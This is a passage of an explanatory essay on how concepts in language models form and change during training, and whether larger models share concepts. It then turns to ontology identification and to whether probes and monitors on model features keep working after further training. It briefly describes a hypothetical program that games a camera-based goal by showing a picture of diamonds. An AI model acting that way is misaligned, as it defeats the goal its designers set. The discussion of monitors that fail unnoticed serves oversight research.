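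Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a way to find these changes without knowing in advance what to look for. Their method, called POLCA, looks at how the loss on a single example changes as the weights move in a particular direction. For an example x and a direction b, the change between two checkpoints is roughly

(b · gradient of the loss on x) × (b · change in the weights)

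plus a correction for curvature. They chose directions in which the loss curves most strongly, followed each example's loss along each direction, and grouped examples whose losses changed at the same times.

One test of POLCA used a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require the model to carry a 1 from the previous column. Grouping digits by their ordinary loss produced no group with more than 51 percent carrying cases, while the best POLCA group had 97 percent. POLCA searches many directions, so it has more chances to find a pure group by luck, but the second direction alone gave a group with 90 percent carrying cases. More than a third of the POLCA groups had a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss had flattened out.

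In a small model trained on Wikipedia, the groups followed grammar. One group consisted of places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. In another direction, phrases that rename a noun improved while similar-looking items in lists got slightly worse, and vice versa. As with the dog and the sparrow in the linear network, this suggests differentiation but does not show that anything changed branches.

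POLCA has worked only in models with up to 40 million parameters, and it needs checkpoints every few steps. Kangaslahti and colleagues also note that a single direction may mix several concepts. But their results show that a smooth loss curve is not evidence for the refinement view.

### A test that would answer these doubts

The experiment with 200 nouns is a good starting point. Researchers should fix the nouns, sentences, layer and rule for near-ties before looking at any results. Each group of nouns should have a similar mix of common and rare words.

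Researchers should extract the hierarchy with several tools, because a reversal that appears with only one may come from the tool or may affect only one part of the model. Distances between activation vectors, measured after subtracting the average vector at each checkpoint, are not affected by feature absorption or by shifts common to all the vectors. The rows of the unembedding matrix show whether the model has regrouped words, apart from their use in any particular sentence. Crosscoders fitted to checkpoints from the whole of training, with several dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties, can identify the features involved.

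The next step is to compare the changes with chance. Suppose 20 percent of the reliable triplets are reversed between step 1,000 and the end of training. If two halves of the sentences at the same checkpoint disagree on 3 percent of those triplets, noise cannot explain the result. To calculate the uncertainty, researchers should resample nouns rather than triplets, because each noun belongs to 19,701 triplets and a single badly measured noun could otherwise look like thousands of independent pieces of evidence.

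Researchers should also repeat the analysis on models trained from different random starts. Pythia has nine such runs for each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) used them to study attention heads that attend to the previous token. The heads developed at nearly the same time in every run, around step 1,000, but often in different layers. Researchers studying concepts should therefore compare the trees and their timing across runs, without assuming that corresponding components will be in the same layers.

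Repeated runs are a strong test of reversals. If early and late trees were random and independent, a given triplet would show the same reversal in all nine runs with probability 6 × (1/9)⁹, or about 1 in 65 million. The 200 nouns form only about 1.3 million triplets, so even one such case would be surprising. However, all the runs use the same kind of text, so their agreement could still come from word frequency or spelling, which the comparison with shuffled labels has to address.

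Finally, researchers should intervene on the model. Besides teaching copies of a checkpoint a new property of one noun, they can remove the direction that separates two groups and check whether the property then spreads as the tree predicts. Removing a random direction of similar strength should have little effect.

Researchers can also change the training itself. In the example with the canary and the sunflower, facts about kind came up one time in five and the triplets reversed at about 6.6τ. If those facts came up two times in five, the triplets would reverse at about 3.1τ. Researchers could train small language models on text with different amounts of such facts and see whether more of them also lead to earlier reversals. He and colleagues needed about 21 hours on one graphics processor for each of their 31-million-parameter models, so several runs of each kind would be practical. If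 more facts about anatomy consistently made the whale join the mammals sooner, with the same nouns, tools and rules in every run, it would be hard to attribute the change to the way it was measured.

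## Whether larger models have different concepts or better versions of the same ones

Developers often get a stronger model by training a larger one from scratch. One view is that models become more alike as they get larger, because they all learn about the same world. Another is that larger models draw distinctions that smaller models and people lack, or group things by different principles. If a larger model just has better versions of the same concepts, its tree should resolve triplets that a smaller model's tree leaves unresolved, for example by showing which two of three finches are most alike. If its concepts are different, the two trees should pair different members of some triplets.

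### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) is the best-known statement of the view that larger models learn better versions of the same concepts. It proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and texts are the shadows, and larger networks supposedly recover more of the reality behind them.

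To compare two models, Huh and colleagues give both the same n items and find each item's k nearest neighbors in each model. The score is the average share of neighbors that the two models have in common:

m = (1/n) Σ_i |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the neighbors of item i in models A and B. Identical neighbors give a score of 1, and unrelated models score about k/(n − 1) by chance. The measure also works when one model processes pictures and the other processes their captions, because a picture and its caption count as the same item.

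Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, using each photograph's 10 nearest neighbors. Models that could solve more of 19 other visual tasks shared more neighbors with one another. On 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbors with vision models, although most of the vision models had never trained on text. The scores reached only about 0.16, or fewer than two neighbors in ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a major difference.

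### Three reasons to converge

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. The first is the number of tasks, because fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few. The second is capacity. If a best representation exists, a larger network is more likely to reach it, while two small networks may settle on different approximations. The third is a bias toward simplicity. Networks tend to find simple solutions that fit the data, and Huh and colleagues think this tendency gets stronger with size.

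Small models may still have different concepts from large ones. Huh and colleagues expect strong models to resemble one another, but "each weak model is weak in its own way", so a small model could group things differently from all the large ones. The hypothesis mainly rules out large differences between two very capable models.

They also describe an idealized case in which convergence is certain. Suppose a network learns to tell things that occur close together from things paired at random. Under some conditions, the similarity it learns between a and b is, apart from a constant,

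K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur together. If canaries appear in one scene in 1,000 overall but in one in 50 of the scenes with robins, the similarity is log 20, or about 3. If every event had exactly one picture and one description, networks for pictures and for text would learn the same similarities. The data alone would fix the endpoint, as they do in the linear network of Saxe and colleagues.

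Real pictures and texts do not match up one to one. No photograph can express a belief in free speech as a sentence can, and a description of a solar eclipse leaves out much of what people see. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and add that systems built for one narrow purpose may not converge. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that researchers still do not agree on what models are supposed to converge to. It also argues that model capacity may not fully explain the similarity between models' representations, because a representation depends on the test data as well as the model.

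### Agreement by chance

Some measures make larger models look more alike even when they have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two causes in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. The first affects measures such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the similarities between items in one model with those in another. Even unrelated vectors get a CKA well above zero if they have many dimensions and there are few test items. The second is that researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to get a high score by chance.

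To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffle the captions among the pictures and recompute the best match. They find a threshold τ that only 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceed, and turn the real score s into

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. A score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125. They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for shared neighbors it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are close together but not on the overall arrangement, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

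Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can itself remove a trend. CKA's chance level differs between layers, and the layer with the highest chance level sets the threshold, even if the best match came from another layer. They tested this on four families of language models. The numbers below are average rank correlations between a language model's size and its CKA with vision models.

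| Family | Parameters | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the model, the correction did not change the direction of the trend in any model family. They consider it an open question whether the overall arrangement converges.

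Their results also cast some doubt on the trend in shared neighbors. Huh and colleagues limit extreme values in the vectors before comparing them. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step for the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models, the trend in CKA went from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in shared neighbors from 0.84 to −0.92. This choice has nothing to do with concepts, yet it can determine whether larger models seem to become more or less like vision models.

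### Broad categories and close neighbors

In a small collection, an item's nearest neighbors may be only loosely similar to it. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten closest to a particular car may just be other vehicles. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the comparison with up to 15 million pictures and captions. With that many items, a car's nearest neighbor in a vision model can be a car in the same pose, while its nearest neighbor in a language model can be a caption about the same make of car. The overlap in nearest neighbors between a vision model and a language model with 3 billion parameters fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

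The overlap stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 percent of items as neighbors instead of the nearest ten items. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. Longer captions improved the agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words per picture, and it remained well below the agreement between two vision models.

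Comparisons between two language models are more relevant to the effect of size because both models learn from text. In the enlarged collections, pairs of the same kind, such as the OpenLLaMA models with 3 billion and 13 billion parameters, still shared between 35 and 62 percent of their neighbors. Similarly, Shi and colleagues found that each doubling of the collection reduced the overlap by about a third for a vision model paired with a language model, but by 14 percent for two vision models and by less than 1 percent for two Pythia models of the same size with different random starts.

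This is good evidence that language models of different sizes agree on many fine distinctions as well as broad ones, but weaker evidence that they share concepts, because two captions with many words in common will probably be neighbors in almost any language model.

It is less clear whether the newest language models are still becoming more like vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that the older trend did not extend to recent ones on tests of reasoning and knowledge. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' overlap with vision models less accurately than the newer models' average overlap did.

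In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) think that poor captions hide part of the trend. Across 21 language models, they found that scores on a general knowledge test had a correlation of 0.26 and 0.46 with overlap with a vision model on two collections with short, noisy captions, but 0.66 on one with detailed captions written by people. The correlation was still 0.59 after a program shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so length does not explain the difference. Skill at mathematics did not correlate significantly with the overlap. Even with good captions, vision and language models shared only a little over 30 percent of their neighbors, compared with about 50 percent for two models of the same kind.

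### The same neighbors in different trees

Two models can agree on every nearest neighbor and still have different concept hierarchies. Suppose both pair canary with robin, salmon with cod, and oak with pine. One model then groups the birds with the fish, while the other groups them with the trees. Their nearest-neighbor overlap at k = 1 is perfect because each item has the same nearest neighbor in both models. But they disagree about which two items are closest in 8 of the 20 possible triplets, those with one bird, one fish and one tree.

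*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) looked for agreement between models beyond the nearest neighbors. It connected all the items in each model with a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that joins them all. Larger models usually shared more of these links, even after the correction for chance. The agreement and its growth with size were much weaker when the lengths of the shared links also had to match.

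However, a spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbor, so much of this agreement repeats the earlier result. Shi and colleagues found that nearest-neighbor links made up about 88 percent of the links that vision and language models shared. The remaining links matched more often than chance, but no trend with model size has been established. In the example with birds, fish and trees, three of the five links in each spanning tree join the pairs, so the two models agree on at least 60 percent of the links even though their upper branches differ.

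A spanning tree also contains less information than a concept hierarchy. If two models both link canary to salmon and salmon to oak, their spanning trees are identical. But if salmon is closer to canary in one model and closer to oak in the other, the closest pair in the only triplet differs between their hierarchies.

The order of all the distances determines every triplet, so it is a better test. Koepke and colleagues measured how similarly models rank the distances between pictures, or their captions, within the same category. Six language models from different families had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, which suggests that language models would have similar trees for these captions. But a caption describes a particular scene, not a general concept such as bird, and the correlation would barely change if one whale moved to a different place among hundreds of other animals.

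Shi and colleagues proved that two idealized learners with different training objectives can agree on the order of distances between items, then simulated such pairs. With up to 2²⁸ training examples, none of 96 pairs agreed on the order of all distances among only eight items. With 2³⁴ examples (about 17 billion), 94 pairs did. Several of the theory's predictions failed in more realistic networks.

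Researchers have also found the same features in different models. Dravid and colleagues, cited by Huh and colleagues, described "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same patterns in many vision models. Among language models, Ge and colleagues found the same two main types of feature history in Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. But two models with the same features can still have different trees if the features differ in strength, as in the canary and sunflower example, where color outweighs kind. Exam concepts appear suddenly between 160 million and 410 million parameters, but this does not establish whether larger models have different concepts or better versions of the same ones, because the count used a dictionary from the largest model.

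### Parents and children at right angles

A more direct way to study hierarchies is to look for the relation between a broad concept and a narrower one. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, represent concepts such as animal and bird as vectors. In their theory, the step from a parent to its child is perpendicular to the parent:

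(v_bird − v_animal) · v_animal = 0

In two dimensions, animal could be (3, 0), bird (3, 2) and fish (3, −2). Moving from animal to bird changes only the second number, so the first, which measures how strongly the point represents animal, stays at 3. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) states the principle that making a concept more specific should not interfere with the broader one. Alternatives such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile form a simplex, which is a triangle for three alternatives and a tetrahedron for four.

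Park and colleagues tested the theory on 957 concepts from WordNet in Google's language model Gemma, and a later version of their paper added Meta's LLaMA-3. They report that the concepts had the predicted geometry. If this holds generally, it could help detect when a concept moves to another branch. For example, if whale moved from fish to mammal during training, the step to whale would be perpendicular to fish at an early checkpoint and to mammal at a later one.

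*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) also reports right angles across all the layers it examined. But groups that don't form a hierarchy can show the same pattern. For example, four unrelated things, such as a canary, a teapot, a senator and a volcano, could have perpendicular vectors of length 1, with the average of those vectors as their "parent". The table shows the cosines, which are 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

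| Vectors compared | Average for WordNet concepts | Four unrelated things |
|---|---|---|
| Child and parent | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Step from parent to child, and parent | about 0 | 0 |
| Steps from parent to two of its children | −0.30 | −0.33 |

The right angle in the second row is therefore not evidence of a hierarchy if the parent's vector is an average of its children's. The first row is more informative because it shows children resemble their parent more than unrelated things resemble their own average.

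Park and colleagues use a more elaborate estimate than an average, but critics found a similar problem with it. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a post that tests their method experimentally, reports right angles almost everywhere, including where there should be none. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* adds theoretical arguments to the criticism.

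A later paper, *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026), tested 120 pairs of broader and narrower mathematical concepts in language models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. With the method of Park and colleagues, the average cosine between the parent and the step to its child was −0.67 to −0.68, where the theory requires 0. For random, unrelated concepts it was −0.70. The vectors also predicted which of two concepts contained the other no better than chance. Mathematical concepts may differ from animals and plants in this respect, but the larger model came no closer to the predicted geometry than the smaller one.

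A hierarchy can exist without exact right angles. Nava shows that in word vectors computed from co-occurrence, the dimension with the most variation separates the broadest groups, and dimensions with less variation separate finer ones. Language models have the same pattern, and so does word2vec, a much simpler method that predates modern language models. A model therefore does not need to be large to have this kind of hierarchy.

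### Comparisons with human categories

If larger models converged on human concepts, their categories should match people's better. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,049 items from classic psychology experiments, in 34 categories such as furniture and birds. For each of more than 40 language models, with 300 million to 72 billion parameters, the researchers clustered the items' vectors into as many groups as there were human categories. They then measured how well the groups matched the categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

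All the models agreed with people better than chance, scoring about 0.55 on average at each model's best layer. Size was not the main factor. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models 100 times larger, and even word2vec came close to recent models. BERT learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, while most newer models predict the next word from the text before it. Shani and colleagues suspect that this difference in training matters more than size.

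The models did much worse on typicality. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a bat, for example, but for most models the correlation with such ratings was below 0.2. A model can therefore put roughly the right items in a category without matching human judgments of which ones are typical.

Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress their concepts more than people do. They score a set of groups by

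L = I + β × D

where I is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is, D is the average squared distance of items from the center of their group, and β sets the balance between the two. For 1,049 items in 34 equal groups, I is log₂ 34, or about 5.1 bits. A lower L means a more efficient set of groups, and human categories scored worse than the models'. But the clustering program chooses groups that make D small, so it has an advantage over human categories whenever D comes from the model's own vectors. The result does not show that the models have discovered better principles for grouping things.

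They also followed one model, OLMo-7B, through 57 checkpoints. Its categories formed quickly, and then the layers that best represented them shifted from late in the network to the middle. Shani and colleagues call this an architectural reorganization. It changes where the model represents the categories rather than which items belong together, so it is not a change in the concept hierarchy. A researcher who compares only one fixed layer could mistake this kind of shift for a change in the hierarchy.

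Odd-one-out judgments provide human triplets directly. In *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), people saw photographs of three objects, such as an abacus, a beetle and a bison, and picked the one least like the other two, which left the closest pair. The collection, called THINGS, has since grown to 4.7 million judgments of 1,854 objects by 12,340 people, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025).

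People sometimes disagree about which two objects in a triplet go together. Based on how often they agree, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) estimates that even a perfect model could predict only about 68 percent of the judgments, compared with 33 percent by guessing. Concepts extracted from LLaMA3-70B predicted less than that 68 percent. Some of the disagreement between people may come from context. Tomato and milk go together when the third object is a table, because both are food, but when the third object is wine, milk and wine may go together as drinks. A single tree does not have to fit all of these judgments, whether they come from people or models.

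Du and colleagues (2025) put millions of such questions to AI models instead of people and worked out the dimensions behind the answers. Many of these dimensions made sense to people, such as whether something is an animal or food. The two main models came from different developers, and one also processed pictures, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size.

These studies offer little evidence that larger models group ordinary objects by principles unfamiliar to people. However, they are not a good test of this, because all the items come from human lists, where a distinction that people have never drawn could not appear. Most of the methods also require access to a model's internal activity, which the developers of the strongest commercial models do not provide.

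### The same tree with different inferences

Two models with identical concept trees could still use their concepts differently. In experiments by Sobotka and colleagues, models of different sizes learned much the same invented tree, but the larger ones relied on it less when they generalized.

People's concepts seem to carry over, at least in part, from one task to another. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared people with GPT-3, a 2020 language model, on three tasks: listing the properties of things, picking similar items from sets of three, and rating the similarity of pairs. Similarities from one of GPT-3's tasks accounted for 69 to 82 percent of the variation in the human results, but for less than half of the variation in GPT-3's own results on the other tasks. A researcher who used only that task would have concluded that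 GPT-3 and people shared a hierarchy, so a single type of question is not enough to compare them. GPT-3 is much weaker than current models, and its inconsistency may not be typical of them.

Koepke and colleagues cite studies in which networks functioned in compatible ways although their internal representations did not align. Two models may therefore share a concept tree or draw the same inferences, but neither proves the other.

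The evidence is strongest for shared neighbors, especially between language models. It suggests that larger language models keep many of the relations smaller ones learn. Similar trees are plausible, but researchers have mostly compared pictures and captions rather than general concepts, and they have not counted reversed triplets across a series of sizes. The few available results on concepts in use show real differences between sizes.

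### Differences between sizes and changes during training

A small and a large model are separate networks, so their concept trees can differ even if neither model reorganized its tree during training. They can also end up with the same tree even if only one of them reorganized.

Random starts also cause differences between models. Pythia includes repeated runs at several sizes, so researchers can separate this effect from that of size. They could extract a tree of the same 200 nouns from every finished run, then count reversed triplets between runs of the same size and between runs of different sizes. If two runs with 410 million parameters differed on 5 percent of the reliable triplets, but runs with 14 million and 410 million parameters differed on 20 percent, random starts could not explain most of the difference between the sizes. Researchers could then use checkpoints from the larger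 runs to test whether those models first grouped the nouns as the smaller models do and regrouped them later.

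## Carrying an interpretation from one stage of a model to the next

Researchers often label a trained model's features, and a developer may attach a monitor to one of them, for example to raise an alarm when a request looks harmful. If the developer then trains the model further, the labels still describe the earlier version. If all the feature directions rotate together, every label can fail at once, but this is easy to fix. If one concept moves to another branch of the hierarchy, its label may still work for most examples and fail unnoticed for the rest.

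### A goal about diamonds

AI safety researchers have long discussed this problem for goals as well as labels. An ontology is the set of kinds, properties and relations that a mind or model uses to represent the world. Ontology identification is the problem of finding what a human concept or goal refers to in a model's ontology.

The standard example is a program whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. When its designers write the goal, the program's model of physics treats atoms as basic objects, so they define diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. Later the program learns nuclear physics. Its new model has protons, neutrons and electrons as basic objects, but not carbon atoms, so the goal, taken literally, no longer refers to anything.

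A chemist would answer that a carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons and its electrons all along. But the program needs a procedure for reaching this answer, and the designers may have to write it before anyone knows the new physics. They could instead define the goal by what the program's camera shows, since the camera's output means the same under any physics. But the program could then meet this goal by holding a picture of diamonds in front of the camera.

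De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this situation an ontological crisis. An agent's goal is defined in terms of its old ontology and may no longer be well defined when the agent adopts a new one. In his example, an agent that understands temperature as the movement of atoms has to keep a region at a certain temperature. It then switches to quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects.

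### Two corridors

De Blanc translates each state of the new ontology into the old one and looks up its value there. The goal takes the form of a utility function U, which gives every old state a number. If φ(i, j) is the probability that new state j corresponds to old state i, the value of new state j is

U′(j) = Σ_i φ(i, j) U(i)

The hard part is finding φ. The names of the states are no help, so de Blanc compares how the states behave. Each ontology has a finite number of states. For every action x, a table Tˣ holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, and a table A holds the probabilities of what the agent senses in each state. The possible actions and sensations stay the same when the ontology changes. De Blanc also needs a map ψ from old states to new ones, and chooses φ and ψ together to minimize

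Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

Here 0 marks the old ontology and 1 the new one. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when predicted probabilities match the true ones and grows as the two differ more. To calculate the first term, one translates a state from the new ontology into the old one, predicts the effect of an action there, translates the result back and compares it with the prediction made directly in the new ontology.

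His example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it senses only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran a search from random starting points, which found several different solutions. The best of ten runs gave this φ:

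| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only old cell 4 had a utility of 1, so only new cell 5 gets that utility. The agent walks to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

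The new middle cell, cell 3, has no counterpart in the old ontology. The map treats it as half old cell 2 and half old cell 3, which leads to bad predictions. An agent that moves right from new cell 3 always arrives in new cell 4, but the route through the old ontology gives this outcome a probability of only 0.36, and arrival at the right end 0.50. The divergence for this one move is −ln 0.36, or about 1.02.

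The original goal carries over because the agent can sense the ends of the corridor. A goal about the interior would carry over less well. Suppose old cell 2 had a utility of 1 and old cell 3 a utility of −1. The new cells would then have utilities of 0, 1, 0.007, −1 and 0. The agent would be almost indifferent to the middle cell, but only because the map splits it between a good old cell and a bad one.

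Even the original goal can be read in two ways, as the right end of the corridor or as the cell three steps from the left end. These are the same cell in the short corridor, but in the long corridor they are cells 5 and 4. De Blanc thinks the second reading stretches plausibility, but the old utility function fits both.

Two different maps can also both be perfect. Suppose an agent knows two identical-looking rooms, A and B, and its only action is to walk to the other room. Its new ontology also has two identical rooms, C and D, with the same action. Matching A with C and B with D gives zero error, but so does matching A with D and B with C. A goal of being in A could therefore become a goal of being in C or a goal of being in D, depending on the map. De Blanc's criterion is deliberately based only on structure, not names, so it cannot distinguish between the two maps.

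De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large ontologies. It also needs an explicit list of states, which a language model does not provide.

### Translating one set of features into another

A theory by Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, works with features instead of states. They imagine a person who judges an AI system's behavior by features such as whether its code is simple or has a security flaw. Let λ(x) be the list of strengths of the person's features in case x, and let R hold the value the person places on each feature. The total value of the case is λ(x) · R. A second set of features, for example an AI model's, describes the same case as λ̂(x). A linear ontology translation is a table of weights M for which

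M λ̂(x) = λ(x)

in every possible case. Lang and Forré had a person and a model in mind, but the equation applies equally well to labels from one checkpoint and features from a later one. Suppose the earlier label is "animal" and the later model has separate features for birds, fish and mammals. With one weight of 1 for each feature, M adds the three together and recovers the label.

The translation also carries values across, because

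λ(x) · R = λ̂(x) · MᵀR

If the person gave "animal" a value of 2, birds, fish and mammals each get a value of 2.

M exists exactly when every old feature is a weighted sum of the new ones across all cases. This can fail because information is missing. For example, if the later model represents canaries and penguins identically, no translation of any kind can recover the label "can fly". It can also fail when the information is present but a weighted sum can't express the label. Suppose a label applies to bouquets that contain red or yellow flowers but not both, and the later model has one feature for red and one for yellow. A purely red bouquet and a purely yellow one should each score 1, so both weights must be 1. A mixed bouquet then scores 2 when it should score 0.

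Lang and Forré also allow for an evaluator who sees only part of what happened and believes that the wrong features are present. They prove that if M correctly translates both the real features and the believed ones, the model's features can express every combination of goal and feedback that the person's features can. If the person could value the features in any way at all, the converse also holds, so a suitable M exists whenever the model's features can express every such combination.

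Even when a translation exists, the available examples may not determine it. In one of their cases, an evaluator overlooks a vulnerability in some code and gives the same feedback as for safe code. That feedback fits both a goal that penalizes vulnerabilities and one that rewards them. A label is ambiguous in the same way if two later features were both active or both inactive in every labeled example. M can then put all its weight on either feature or divide it between them, as with the two readings of the goal in the corridor.

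Lang and Forré point out that sparse autoencoders do something very similar, since they map a model's activity linearly to features people can interpret. They propose using a large AI model as the source of the second set of features but have not tested the idea.

### What each kind of change does to a label

A change of code is the easiest kind of change to repair. Suppose a model represents each of four items by two numbers, and a probe labels an item "yellow" when its first number is positive. Training then rotates the plane of these two numbers by 90 degrees.

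| Item | Before | After | Old probe | Realigned probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| canary | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| sunflower | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| robin | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 |
| rose | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 |

The old probe now picks out the plants. A researcher can repair it without reconsidering what "yellow" means by running the same items through both checkpoints, finding the rotation that best matches the two sets of vectors, and applying it to the probe. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post by an independent researcher, describes a similar case with nine small Pythia models that started from different random weights. A sparse autoencoder from one model reconstructed another's activity so badly that its score was negative, but the features matched after a rotation.

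Realigning with a rotation cannot hide a regrouping, because a rotation preserves all distances. A more flexible linear map can hide one by stretching the space. In the earlier example of the canary and the rose, stretching reversed every triplet, yet "yellow" and "animal" both remained readable. Labels that still work are therefore weak evidence that the hierarchy has stayed the same.

Differentiation often leaves the old label correct but less specific than the new ones. Nuclear physics divides carbon atoms into isotopes with different numbers of neutrons, and "carbon" still applies to them all. The designers of the diamond program may be happy to count diamonds made of carbon-13, which is stable, but they might not want ones made of radioactive carbon-14. Counting every isotope is a sensible default. There is no such default for heat and temperature, because the Florentine "degree of heat"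 does not survive as a broader concept that includes both. Suppose an old instruction says to keep a bath's degree of heat below that of a cup of boiling water. A lukewarm bath has a lower temperature than the cup but contains more heat, so whether it meets the requirement depends on which quantity the instruction refers to. Whoever is responsible for the instruction has to choose, and old records may not help if its author never distinguished the two.

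When features coalesce, an earlier label may no longer match any single feature. For example, a developer might use a feature for the English word "boss" to count how often the word appears in English text. Further training might then merge that feature with those for the same meaning in other languages, leaving the model with one feature for "boss" in any language and another for English text.

| Text | "Boss" feature | English feature | Old label |
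|---|---|---|---|
| English word for "boss" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| French word for "boss" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Another English word | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No linear translation works. The second row requires a weight of 0 for the "boss" feature, and the third requires a weight of 0 for the English feature, so the first row would also get 0. A rule that requires both features to be active recovers the label, as long as the model still represents the language of the text.

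Branch movement causes a different difficulty. An assistant might have been told before Copernicus to record every planet's position in the sky, when "planet" meant seven bodies, including the Sun and the Moon. If the assistant still goes by the word "planet" after Copernicus, it stops recording the Sun and the Moon and has to record the Earth, which has no position in the sky. If it goes by the old list, it records the right seven bodies but can't tell whether to record Uranus, which astronomers discovered in 1781. A rule such as "whatever moves against the fixed stars" covers Uranus, but it also covers comets, which many earlier astronomers thought were in the air. Each choice preserves part of the old concept, which is how Kuhn's incommensurability shows up in practice.

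Such a move may barely change an average score. If a label for fish used to include whales, and whales make up 1 percent of the test examples, a monitor that now misses whales loses at most one percentage point of accuracy. The change shows up in the examples that the old and new groupings classify differently.

### Probes on later checkpoints and fine-tuned models

Researchers usually score a probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

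Probes can remain useful through long stretches of pretraining. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) uses probes to predict how well a model will do on test questions. A probe trained on OLMo 3 at step 200,000 still had an AUC of about 0.75 at the end of pretraining. On Apertus-8B, a probe from step 400,000 had an AUC of 0.74 at step 2,627,000. Another type of probe, which uses a small trainable add-on, fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints, so durability depends partly on the probe's design. Step 400,000 is only about 15 percent of the way through the Apertus run, but both models were already long past the first few thousand steps when the probes were trained. In Pythia, many feature directions turn sharply near step 1,000, and it would be much harder for a probe trained before that turn to stay accurate.

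Fine-tuning also leaves many probes usable. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models to distinguish unsafe requests, such as killing a person, from safe ones that contain the same alarming words, such as killing a computer process. Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model: the developer's chat model and a distilled model trained on 800,000 examples prepared with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The angles in the table show how far the direction from safe to unsafe requests had turned.

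| Base model | AUC on base | Change on distilled model | Turn | Change on chat model | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

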